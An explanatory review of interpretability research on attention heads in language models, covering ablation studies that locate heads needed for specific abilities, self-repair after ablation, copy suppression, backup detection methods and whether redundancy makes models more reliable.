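$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \frac{1}{2M} \lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

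The first term measures how badly a solution fits the $M$ runs. The second adds up the absolute values of all the effects, weighted by $\lambda$. The effects total 40 in the first solution and 60 in the second, so the Lasso selects the first. The researchers also balanced the runs, removing each head about equally often over the whole experiment, as in the toy table.

The method assumes that the effects of removing heads add up, which isn't true of backup heads. Suppose D and F back each other up, so that removing either one alone has no effect but removing both lowers the score by 20 points. Run 3, which removes both, now gives 30% instead of 50%. The best solution becomes B = −40, F = −10 and everything else zero, which overstates B's effect and misses C's.

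In the real experiments, the search would more often miss backups. To find the heads that Llama-3.1-8B uses for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Bair and colleagues used 100 runs that each removed about 2% of the heads. Any particular pair of heads has only about a 4% chance of being removed together in at least one of those runs, so two heads that cover for each other would both look useless. The search is therefore more likely to find abilities and heads that have no backup.

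Each head was also absent from only about two of the 100 runs, along with some twenty others each time, so the estimates are noisy. Bair and colleagues checked them against the ranking they got from removing each head on its own. With 100 runs, the search found, on average, half of the top two heads, a third of the top five and a fifth of the top ten. Tripling the number of runs raised these shares to 67%, 53% and 27%.

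### What happens when five heads are gone

Bair and colleagues tested six models from the Llama and Qwen families. For each ability, they zeroed the five heads with the largest estimated effects, after excluding heads whose removal damaged many tasks. They then scored the model on the full dataset and on four tests of general knowledge and common sense (HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC-Challenge and MMLU). The table gives the results for the mathematics heads.

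| Model | GSM8K, intact | Points lost | Share of score lost | Points lost, general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9% | 22.8 | 69% | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7% | 40.8 | 62% | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5% | 40.6 | 52% | 1.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5% | 31.7 | 50% | 0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6% | 60.5 | 73% | 1.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8% | 23.3 | 51% | 0.2 |

Most of the loss in Llama-3.1-8B came from two heads, L16H21 (head 21 in layer 16) and L15H13. Removing only these two caused a loss of about 35 points. Earlier work on arithmetic had found that L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in an expression and L15H13 to the second, so in this case the heads whose removal does selective damage also have readable attention patterns.

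GSM8K scores fall easily when heads are disabled. Zeroing the outputs of five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by 6.0 points on average and its scores on the general tests by only about 1 point, so a crude comparison would make even random heads seem specialised for mathematics. But zeroing the selected heads lowered the GSM8K score by nearly seven times as much, with no more harm to the general scores. Replacing the selected heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros gave a similar GSM8K loss of 36.3 points.

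Removing the five GSM8K heads also cut the score on Arithmetic, a set of short sums, from 85.3% to 25.1%. Bair and colleagues scored Arithmetic as multiple choice, like the general tests, so this result is evidence against the idea that the heads support long written answers of any kind. That idea was otherwise plausible, because GSM8K requires several steps of working and the general tests require only a choice among answers. Removing heads selected on Arithmetic lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2 points and barely changed the scores on the general tests.

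For other abilities, the effect varied more between models. Removing five heads lowered the Llama models' scores on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, by only 7 to 12 points, but left all three Qwen models solving less than 5% of the tasks. The most extreme case was swearing, where removing a single head from Llama-3.1-8B cut the number of swear words by 82% on prompts that asked for them, but the researchers used only 12 such prompts, half of which they had also used to find the heads.

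These heads are necessary but not sufficient. When Bair and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the task's heads and removing most of the others, the models performed poorly. L16H21 may fetch a number needed for the sum, but other parts of the model have to determine how it is used.

### Heads that many abilities depend on

Removing the heads that Bair and colleagues set aside does more damage. The researchers call these universal heads and found them in all three Llama models and two of the Qwen models, always in the first two layers. Removing L1H29 from Llama-3.1-8B cut its GSM8K score from 78.5% to about 1% and its scores on Arithmetic and both programming tests to zero. On GSM8K, the model often repeated one sentence of its working. When asked for a program, it returned the same prime-checking function whatever the task.

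"Universal" is a slight overstatement. Removing L1H29 hardly affected rhyming or swearing. Removing L1H31, in the same layer, hurt mathematics about as much as removing L1H29 did and lowered the HellaSwag score by 48 points, but left MMLU almost unchanged.

The universal head L0H31 attends overwhelmingly to the first token, a pattern that usually suggests an idle head. Without it, the share of HumanEval programming tasks the model solved fell from 68.3% to zero. Bair and colleagues suggest that it may help set up the attention sinks in later layers.

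Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, came across a similar dependence in two small reasoning models. Removing one head from each lowered their GSM8K scores from 60.4% to 2.6% and from 68.8% to 1.4%. In the larger model, however, one of three randomly chosen early heads also lowered the score by 45 points when removed. Mishra draws no conclusion from the test and did not check whether the models could still write coherent text, so the lower scores are not evidence that these heads are specialised for mathematics.

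### Whether larger models concentrate abilities more

Bair and colleagues conclude that abilities are more localised in larger models, because removing five heads usually lowers their scores by more points. Their results support this only in part. Llama-3.1-8B lost more points on GSM8K than Llama-3.2-1B, but the smaller model started with only 32.9 points and lost a larger share of them. Five heads are about 1% of the smaller model's heads and 0.5% of the larger model's, which favours the researchers' interpretation. Among the Qwen models, the 7-billion-parameter model lost the most points and the 14-billion-parameter model the fewest. On MBPP, the smallest Qwen model lost the most.

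There is better evidence that heads specialise differently in models of different sizes. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the heads that mattered for GSM8K lowered the Arithmetic score only from 51.7% to 49.7%. In the two larger Llama models, removing the GSM8K heads cut Arithmetic scores by more than 50 points. The GSM8K heads in the smallest model therefore probably don't do simple calculation.

The small Llama models also have heads that seem to handle a particular question format. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing one head, L0H22, reduced scores to about chance on all three subjects of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The model's MMLU score fell from 45.9% to 24.6%, where guessing would give 25%. Scores on tests of other kinds changed by less than 2 points on average. Bair and colleagues suggest that the head handles knowledge questions in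 multiple-choice form, since one head is unlikely to hold the model's knowledge of biology, chemistry and history. Removing it did not hurt scores on ARC-Challenge, a science exam that is also multiple choice, possibly because test software often scores MMLU by the letter of the answer and ARC-Challenge by its wording. The researchers found no such head in Llama-3.1-8B.

Whether damage counts as selective always depends on which tests are compared. If the tests had covered only biology questions, L0H22 would have looked like a biology head.

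### How separate the abilities are

Mishra tested selectivity more strictly, and the heads did not prove specific to reasoning. The study used two Qwen models and two DeepSeek models trained to reason at length. Mishra ranked heads by how much removing them harmed reasoning, then ranked them again after subtracting the harm to a comparable task without reasoning. If some heads serve reasoning in particular, the two rankings should differ. They did, but no more than the second ranking differed between one half of the data and another.

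This is compatible with the finding about L16H21 and L15H13. Mishra compared rankings that included heads needed for everything, while Bair and colleagues filtered those out and looked at the top five. A model could easily have two or three specialised heads and a thousand others whose effects on different tasks cannot be told apart. But a few clear cases don't justify sorting all of a model's heads into reasoning heads and general heads. Results can also differ between closely related models. The copying heads that Huang selected affected copying more selectively than random heads did in DistilGPT2, but not in GPT-2 small.

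Which heads appear important also depends on how harm is measured. A reasoning model has usually stated the answer in its working before it gives its final answer, so repeating it is easy and removing a head rarely changes the final-answer score. When Mishra chose which heads to prune by their effect on the final answer, two models with 1.5 billion parameters ended up 27.6 and 32.2 points less accurate than when the heads were chosen by their effect on the reasoning.

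A head that helps with one ability can impair another. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, searched for groups of up to three heads whose removal would improve performance on a task, then checked the chosen group on questions not used in the search. They found an improvement in all 12 combinations of three models and four tasks. Most of the improvements were small, but the largest raised SmolLM3's score on short sums from 70.4% to 83.5%.

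Their explanation uses a small model trained on two tasks that share an input feature. One task requires multiplying the feature by $a$, and the other requires ignoring it. The model must use one weight $w$ for both, so the squared errors are $(a-w)^2$ and $w^2$, and the best compromise is $w = a/2$. After training, one head contributes nearly all of $w$. Removing that head brings $w$ close to zero, which almost eliminates the error on the second task and roughly quadruples it on the first. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that this happens in SmolLM3, but the example shows how a well-trained model can perform better on some tasks without one of its heads.

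### Whether one head has one job

A head that is necessary for one ability can also do many things that researchers haven't identified. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found heads that met their strict definition of an induction head on random tokens and also did more abstract matching. When the same sentence appeared in English, French and German, one of these heads attended to the word that should come next in meaning, even where the word order differed.

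Luger and colleagues used their HeadVis tool to examine attention heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 on ordinary text instead of a chosen task. In a poem, one induction head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It still copied what had followed the earlier match, but it matched by rhyme instead of by identical word.

Earlier work described another head as selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages that activated it most strongly contained such a question. In dialogues and lists of labelled reviews, it seemed to find whatever content the model had marked as relevant and copy it forward. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one general function that includes picking answers, but they have no description precise enough to test.

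A third head, which measures line width and also joins the halves of years such as 1776, does seem to have separate jobs, because its queries, keys and outputs fall into distinct clusters for each job. The description of this head was still incomplete. The researchers assumed it handled all years from 1000 to 1999 until they tried every year in one sentence and found that its attention was strong only up to 1986.

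A narrow test can also confirm a role that explains little of what a head does elsewhere. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of cases, one head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. In ordinary text, many of the head's strongest examples did not fit this pattern, and some did not involve places.

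Attention heads may normally have several jobs, at least in small models. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined every head in GPT-2 small by breaking the outputs of attention layers into simpler features. Only 14 of the 144 heads seemed like they might have a single job. For one of the others, the researchers tested two suspected jobs separately, and removing that head did more harm on both tests than removing any other head in its layer. *Successor Heads* (2023) found that, in natural text, a head known for producing the next item in a sequence, such as "third" after "second", also helped with acronyms and with copying earlier words.

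L16H21 is a mathematics head in the sense that removing it reduces performance in mathematics more than in any other ability tested. It may also have other functions in text that no benchmark covers. This result doesn't establish whether a head keeps the same role on new inputs or in another training run.

### A possible single point of failure

A specialised head with no backup is a single point of failure for the ability that depends on it, and a universal head is a single point of failure for much of what the model does. Grouped-query attention can increase this risk. In Qwen-2.5-3B, three of the five heads that matter most for GSM8K are in the same layer and share one set of keys and values, so an error in a shared key could cause errors in all three.

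But ablation replaces a head's output at every position in every text, and nothing like that normally happens to a model in use. The intact Llama-3.1-8B gets 21.5% of GSM8K problems wrong, and removing L16H21 and L15H13 makes it fail on about another 35%. That increase shows how many answers depend on these heads. It doesn't show how many of the original errors began with one of them reading the wrong number, which could be almost none. Estimating that would require taking problems the intact model gets wrong, patching in the head's output from a matched problem it gets right, and counting how often this corrects the answer.

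A head can also cause an error while working as usual. Olsson and colleagues followed a model's predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter". Once induction heads had formed, the model became worse at predicting "Potter", because it now predicted "Dursley" again. The same copying improved its predictions for most of the repeated phrases in the passage, so the heads would appear helpful in an ablation scored on the whole text.

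## Self-repair: what happens when other heads make up for a loss

When researchers ablate a head, the model often loses less than the head was contributing, because later parts of the model change what they contribute. This partial recovery is called self-repair. It makes ablation understate how much a head matters, and it could mean that models contain backup components. Researchers first studied self-repair closely in GPT-2 small, on a sentence-completion task.

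### The name task in GPT-2 small

Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". According to *Interpretability in the Wild*, it does this in three steps. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared, and some induction heads detect this by a different method. At the last word, "to", a second group of heads attends to the repeated "John" and changes the queries of later heads so that they attend less to either "John". Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output, which raises its logit.

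Negative name movers lower the logit of the name that the main name movers promote. The researchers speculated that these heads let the model hedge, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes. Backup name movers take over the copying when researchers remove the main name movers.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how contributions shift between these heads. They zeroed the three main name movers and recorded how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

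| | Intact model | Three name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight known backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Lead of "Mary" over "John" | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The three heads contributed 2.52 logits to the model's lead for "Mary", but removing them reduced that lead by only 0.28. The eight backups account for 1.11 of the recovery, about half, and the other 133 heads for 1.16. Those 133 heads, which include the negative name movers, together went from reducing the lead to increasing it. The head contributions do not add up to the lead because feed-forward layers also contribute.

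### A whole layer at a time

Self-repair also occurs in a larger model and with a larger ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on 15 other prompts, and measured each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer.

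In one example of the Hydra effect, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late feed-forward layers, which in the intact model had lowered the score of the answer that attention layers were promoting, lowered it less after the ablation. The effect is named after the mythical Hydra, which grows new heads when one is cut off, but the model's recovery was only partial on average.

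For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less harm than losing its direct contribution alone would cause. It was expected to do at least as much, because later layers may also need the layer's output. The harm from ablation and the size of the direct contribution were only weakly correlated, except in the late layers.

Self-repair does not depend on dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training and so might teach a model to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues observed self-repair in a model trained without dropout.

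### A head that suppresses copying

The negative heads turn out to have a general function outside the name task. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied L10H7, one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small. They describe its work on a phrase such as "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier layers predict that "love" will come again, because it is already in the text.
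2. L10H7 detects this prediction and attends back to "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

To test this description, they deleted everything L10H7 does except these steps. The remaining steps preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions in ordinary web text. They also examined the head's weights and found that, for 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most.

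Copy suppression produces self-repair even when no backup head takes over the copying. In the name task, L10H7 lowers the score of "Mary" because the name movers are promoting that name. If an experimenter removes the name movers, L10H7 has less to suppress and lowers the score less. The lead of "Mary" therefore falls by less than the name movers had added.

McDougall and colleagues estimated how much of the recovery comes from this. They removed the three name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change. The backup heads, by contrast, had opposed "Mary" little or not at all before the ablation and supported it afterwards. McDougall and colleagues conclude that the backups use another mechanism, so the name task involves at least two kinds of self-repair at once.

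### Single heads on ordinary text

A prompt that always ends in one of two names could make self-repair look tidier than it usually is. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) therefore removed heads one at a time on a million tokens of general text, using Pythia-1B and several other models. They used resample ablation and calculated

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

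Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token, and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, ablating it makes $\Delta DE$ about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect, to measure the head performing its main function. Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, and removing these heads still noticeably lowered the correct answer's logit. Self-repair also varied widely between tokens for the same head. On some tokens almost none of the loss was recovered, and on others the correct answer's logit ended up higher than before the head was removed. An average recovery of 60% for a head would therefore be a poor guide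 to the recovery on any particular prediction.

Part of the recovery involves no head or neuron at all. Before computing logits, a model divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length, a step called normalisation. A useful head usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so ablating it tends to make the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and everything that remains becomes larger. For a head in the last layer, with nothing after it but normalisation, the change is

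$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributed 0.5, and ablating it makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. Normalisation has made up for 0.19 of the 0.5, although no other component has taken over the head's function.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. Its contribution depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the ratio $S/S'$ was above 1 in 91% of cases with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token.

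Another part of self-repair comes from a small number of feed-forward neurons that partly erase the head's contribution in the intact model and erase less once the head is removed. Different neurons do this on different prompts. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation. They speculate that layers gradually refine a shared prediction, in which case self-repair could be a side effect.

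### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

To tell backups from idle heads, Gong and colleagues proposed a method they call conditional co-ablation. The experimenter supplies a set $S$ of main heads, measures what removing a candidate head $u$ does while the main heads are present, and measures it again after removing them. The candidate's score is the growth in its effect:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}})$$

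$z_M$ is the list of logits after removing the heads in $M$, and $z_\emptyset$ is the list for the intact model. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change $v$ in the logits. For one prompt, with $p_i$ the intact model's probability for token $i$, it is

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i (v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

This ignores an equal increase in all logits, because that does not change the probabilities, and gives more weight to tokens to which the intact model assigned high probability. The method averages $\mathcal{E}$ over prompts.

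In a small hypothetical example, a model can only answer "Mary" or "John". Head A gives "Mary" a lead of 2 logits. Head B adds nothing while A works, but provides the same 2-logit lead if A is removed. Head N adds nothing.

| Heads removed | Lead of "Mary" |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| A | 2 |
| B | 2 |
| N | 2 |
| A and N | 2 |
| A and B | 0 |

Removing any one head has no effect, so all three would seem useless if tested one at a time. We now score B and N, with A as the main head. The intact model gives "Mary" a probability of about 0.88 and "John" 0.12. With two possible answers, $\mathcal{E}$ equals the product of the probabilities times the squared change in the lead. Once A is gone, removing B changes the lead by 2, so B's effect is 0.88 × 0.12 × 2² ≈ 0.42. B had no effect in the intact model, so its score is also 0.42. N has no effect in either case and scores 0.

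Gong and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that some backups cannot be distinguished from idle heads in the intact model by each head's own activity, gradient and ablation effect alone. They also show that the change in a head's effect on the logits when a set of other heads is removed includes every interaction between that head and the set, even those that involve three or more heads. The method needs only two runs per candidate (over a batch of prompts) instead of a test of every combination.

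One test on the GPT-2 name task used the three name movers as the main set and ranked the other 141 heads. The ranking identified the eight known backups with a ROC-AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best of the standard importance scores computed on the intact model. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so most of the improvement came from subtracting the effect each head had before the removal. The ranking was less accurate at the top, where only four of the first eight heads were known backups.

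Backups can be detected in an intact model, despite the low score of 0.665. Without removing anything, Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers across prompts, and this reached 0.93. Ranking heads by how much they attended to "Mary" from the final position reached 0.96, although that requires knowing what a name mover looks like. Backups are hard to find when each head is judged separately by its importance.

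Other tests support the claim that the method finds heads that carry the repair:

- **A different main set.** From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the effect of removing them. Using those as the main set gave a ROC-AUC of only about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much damage the model suffers.
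- **Preventing the response.** They removed the name movers and held the eight top-ranked heads at their intact outputs, so that these heads could not adapt. The lead of "Mary" fell by a further 0.90. Doing this to the eight known backups cost 0.57, and to random heads 0.27, with a wide spread. The list of known backups is therefore probably incomplete.

The evidence outside the name task is weaker. In 12 tests covering four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, the score agreed with direct measurements of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also used the method on eight other models to choose induction heads that make up for missing ones. The heads it chose beat random heads every time, but beat the next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight models.

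### The argument that no reserve switches on

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that apparent self-repair comes from connections already at work in the intact model, rather than from a reserve that the model activates in response to damage.

Deleting a component (ablation) tests only one level of damage. If a later component responds, that single measurement cannot show whether it has switched on or always responds in proportion to its input. Across several levels of damage, a switch should show a flat response followed by a rise, whereas a proportional response should show a straight line.

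Ahmad and colleagues varied the damage in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters while asking them whether short statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two feed-forward neurons, which they call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. They set the core's activation to different values between the one it had on a statement and the one it had on the partner. The dose $\lambda$ is +1 in the intact model and −1 when the core has the partner's value. At the midpoint, $\lambda$ is 0 and the core no longer favours either answer.

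At each dose they measured $E$, how much a later component supports the right answer. They did this by swapping in the value that component takes on the partner statement and recording how far the right answer's lead falls. Their proposed law is

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

"Own" is the part of the component's support that does not depend on the core, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the component responds to the core. A component with negative $\gamma$, which Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight, supports the right answer more as the core's signal weakens. A component with positive $\gamma$, which they call a relay, passes the core's signal on.

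For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, on true statements, own is −0.33 and $\gamma$ is −0.73. The law predicts an effect of −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 at the midpoint and +0.40 with the core fully reversed, so the neuron gradually goes from opposing the right answer to supporting it. The measured values at the two ends were −1.42 and +0.47, so the law predicts the change of sign correctly but the size of the effect only roughly.

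On this view, a standard ablation sets $\lambda$ to a value that nobody deliberately chose. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting the activation to 2 gives $\lambda$ = 0, which removes exactly the information about truth. Setting it to zero gives $\lambda$ = −2, which pushes the model further towards "false" than the false statement does.

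Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions downstream of the cores, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. A direction here is a single neuron, or a single component of the output of a head or feed-forward layer, that writes a fixed pattern to the residual stream in varying amounts. Of the 81, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Directions whose input weights better matched what the core writes tended to respond more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the match and $\gamma$.

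The figure of 68 counts directions that respond to the core, but a non-zero slope does not prove that the response is a straight line. Two intermediate doses that the researchers left out of the fit give better evidence of its shape. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at those doses, depending on the model, but joining the neighbouring measurements predicted the points better, and so did a slightly curved fit. The test is evidence against a sharp switch, but Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that it shows only that the response is smooth, not that it is straight.

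They also applied the law to whole heads in the GPT-2 name task. They used the two name movers in layer 9 as the core and tested ten heads in the two layers above. Seven fitted the law, all with negative slopes. L10H7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two of the other three heads hardly responded. The third, the second negative name mover, followed a curve because it responded to the core mostly through L10H7. When the researchers controlled L10H7 as well, its response became nearly linear.

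Most of the evidence for the law comes from one true/false task, read at one position in the text, and from directions selected for their connection to truth words. The law covers only doses between −1 and +1, because the response levels off beyond that. Ordinary ablations often fall outside this range. In GPT-2, mean ablation did so for 8% of prompt pairs with one of the two core heads and for 40% with the other.

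### Where the two accounts conflict

Gong and colleagues describe backup heads as dormant until the main heads fail, while Ahmad and colleagues say that nothing switches on. Gong and colleagues' own data favour the second view. They weakened the three name movers in steps of 25% instead of removing them completely, and measured how much the lead of "Mary" fell when they also removed a backup. The drop was 0.047 with the name movers intact, and rose to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 as they were weakened, in almost equal steps with no sign of a threshold. The known backups also added a total of 0.57 logits in the intact model, so they were never fully dormant.

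But a smooth response does not rule out a backup head. For example, the main head in each of two models might add 3 logits to the right answer. In the first model, a second head always subtracts a third of what the main head adds. In the other, a backup head adds 1 logit when the main head is removed.

| | With a counterweight | With a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in the intact model | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
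| Lead without the main head | 0 | 1 |
| Loss | 2 | 2 |
| Self-repair | 1 | 1 |
| Lead without either | 0 | 0 |

Rushing and Nanda's formula gives the same self-repair for both models, but only the second still prefers the right answer. The counterweight has only stopped opposing the right answer. Conditional co-ablation distinguishes the two cases. A backup gets a positive score because it matters more once the main head is gone, while this counterweight gets a negative score because it matters less.

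Ahmad and colleagues' definition covers both kinds, because a negative slope only means that support for the right answer grows as the core weakens. A component with a negative slope opposes the right answer in the intact model only if own is smaller than the size of $\gamma$. One of their seven heads is the third name mover, which normally helps the model to answer "Mary", and they label five others as backups, so it is misleading to say that all seven were holding the answer back. L10H7 was holding it back, and it fits the strict idea of a counterweight well. The known backups tripled their direct support for "Mary", from 0.57 to 1.68, which is more than a removal of opposition.

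Both accounts can therefore be right about the name task. Some heads provide more support when the main name movers fail, and they respond gradually through connections that are always there. Ahmad and colleagues found that the ten heads responded more strongly when their query weights matched the core's output, which suggests such a connection, through which the name movers influence where later heads attend.

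The results for one head, L10H6, differ somewhat between two studies. Gong and colleagues present it as a typical backup, whose direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed three name movers. Ahmad and colleagues exchanged the names in two of those heads instead, and found a slope of −0.012 for L10H6, too small to distinguish from zero. When they computed the baseline another way, all ten heads responded. Testing both methods on the same main heads at the same doses would help to settle this.

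Normalisation is a third source of apparent repair, and how much it contributes depends on the intervention. Gong and colleagues repeated their ablations with the normalisation scale fixed at its values in the intact model. The known backups kept 81% of their growth. The ROC-AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983 because rescaling had been inflating the effects of unrelated heads. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that normalisation could explain at most 4.5% of the changes they audited. It also could not turn opposition into support, since dividing by a positive number never changes a sign. Their result is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of about 30%, because Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's value with another one, which need not shorten the residual stream. They accept that deletion usually does shorten it.

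### Whether models recover from damaged input

Users often give models text with typing errors, missing words or faulty transcription. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (September 2026), Garg and Beck tested whether models recover from such errors. They gave questions on science, common sense and short passages of text to five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They deleted words, replaced words with others such as "the" and "of", scrambled letters ("George wnats to wram his hndas quickly"), or inserted irrelevant sentences. None of these changes altered the correct answer.

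The models still answered many damaged questions correctly, but accuracy fell steadily as the damage increased. Deleting and replacing words reduced accuracy the most, and adding irrelevant sentences reduced it the least. Accuracy fell more on questions about a passage than on the science and common-sense questions.

To test whether particular heads were responsible for the recovery, Garg and Beck trained a small transformer with 10 layers of 8 heads and no feed-forward layers. It learned to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and saw only intact sequences in training. They then replaced some of the numbers with zeros and disabled 4, 6 or all 8 heads in one layer at a time by making them attend equally to every earlier position. The table gives the accuracy averaged over the 10 layers.

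| Numbers replaced | No heads disabled | 4 heads | 6 heads | 8 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 68.3% | 65.3% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

Disabling heads made little difference, so recovery does not seem to depend on a few special heads in a typical layer. The average could still hide one important layer. At 30% damage, a loss of 20 points in one layer and none in the other nine would also produce the 65% average. Garg and Beck never disabled heads in several layers at once, so heads in other layers may have compensated. The disabled heads also still passed on an average of the earlier text, which is a milder intervention than setting their output to zero.

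Garg and Beck used patching to get some idea of what happens instead. They ran the model on the damaged sequence and restored the vectors at some positions to their values from the clean run. In the first layer, restoring a damaged position had about 20 times as much effect on the answer as restoring an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring undamaged positions had more effect, and near the end almost all the effect came from restoring the last position, where the model makes its prediction. They found a similar shift in the five larger models. So information from the damaged words spreads to the rest of the text early on, and correcting the original positions later has little effect.

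This kind of recovery differs from self-repair after an ablation because all the model's parts still work, and the text itself often contains the missing information more than once. In a sequence that rises by 2 each time, the model can work out the step from any two neighbouring numbers that were left unaltered. Garg and Beck never altered the last number, so the model can then give the right answer without reconstructing any of the altered numbers. Neither Gong and colleagues nor Ahmad and colleagues tested this kind of recovery.

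Garg and Beck also trained a probe on the first layer's output to predict whether one of the five larger models would fail on a damaged question. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.78. Flagging the riskiest 10% of questions caught 16% to 33% of the failures, depending on the model. The amount of damage varied between questions, so the probe may have succeeded partly by detecting how damaged the text was.

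Training on damaged text improved recovery more directly. After further training on sequences with half of the numbers replaced, the small model's accuracy did not fall to 50% until damage reached 90%, compared with 40% before this training. Its accuracy on clean sequences fell only from 99.9% to 99.7%, but training with 90% of the numbers replaced cut it to 60%. Similar training helped Llama-3-8B, mostly on questions about a passage, but no single level of damage worked best for every task.

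## Whether spreading a function over more heads makes it more reliable

Engineers often protect a system by giving it several parts that can do the same job, in the way that an aircraft with two engines can fly on one. By the same reasoning, a model should be more reliable if it spreads each function over many heads. The argument needs four premises:

1. Each head can do the job well enough alone.
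2. The heads rarely fail on the same input.
3. A head that fails does not spoil the work of the others.
4. The job is one that we want the model to do.

A toy calculation shows how much depends on whether the heads fail together. Suppose each head fails on 10% of inputs, and the model gives a wrong answer only if all of its heads fail. If $k$ heads fail independently with probability $p$, they all fail with probability $p^k$. If misleading inputs cause the failures and mislead every head alike, the joint probability stays near $p$ however many heads there are. In a mixed case, a share $c$ of inputs misleads every head, and on the rest each head fails for its own reasons with probability $r$:

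$$P(\text{all fail}) = c + (1-c)\,r^k$$

With $c = 0.08$ and $r = 0.022$, a single head still fails on about 10% of inputs.

| Number of heads | Independent failures | Shared failures | Mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 8.04% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 10% | 8.00% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 10% | 8.00% |

In the mixed case, a second head removes nearly all the failures that extra heads can remove.

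Because heads' outputs are added together, a head that writes the wrong thing can do more damage than a missing one. Suppose three heads each raise the logit of "Rome" by 2 relative to "Paris", and the rest of the model gives "Paris" a lead of 3, so "Rome" leads by 3. If one head outputs nothing, "Rome" still leads by 1. If a misleading input makes that head favour "Paris" by 2 instead, "Paris" leads by 1. Zero ablation tests only the case where the head outputs nothing.

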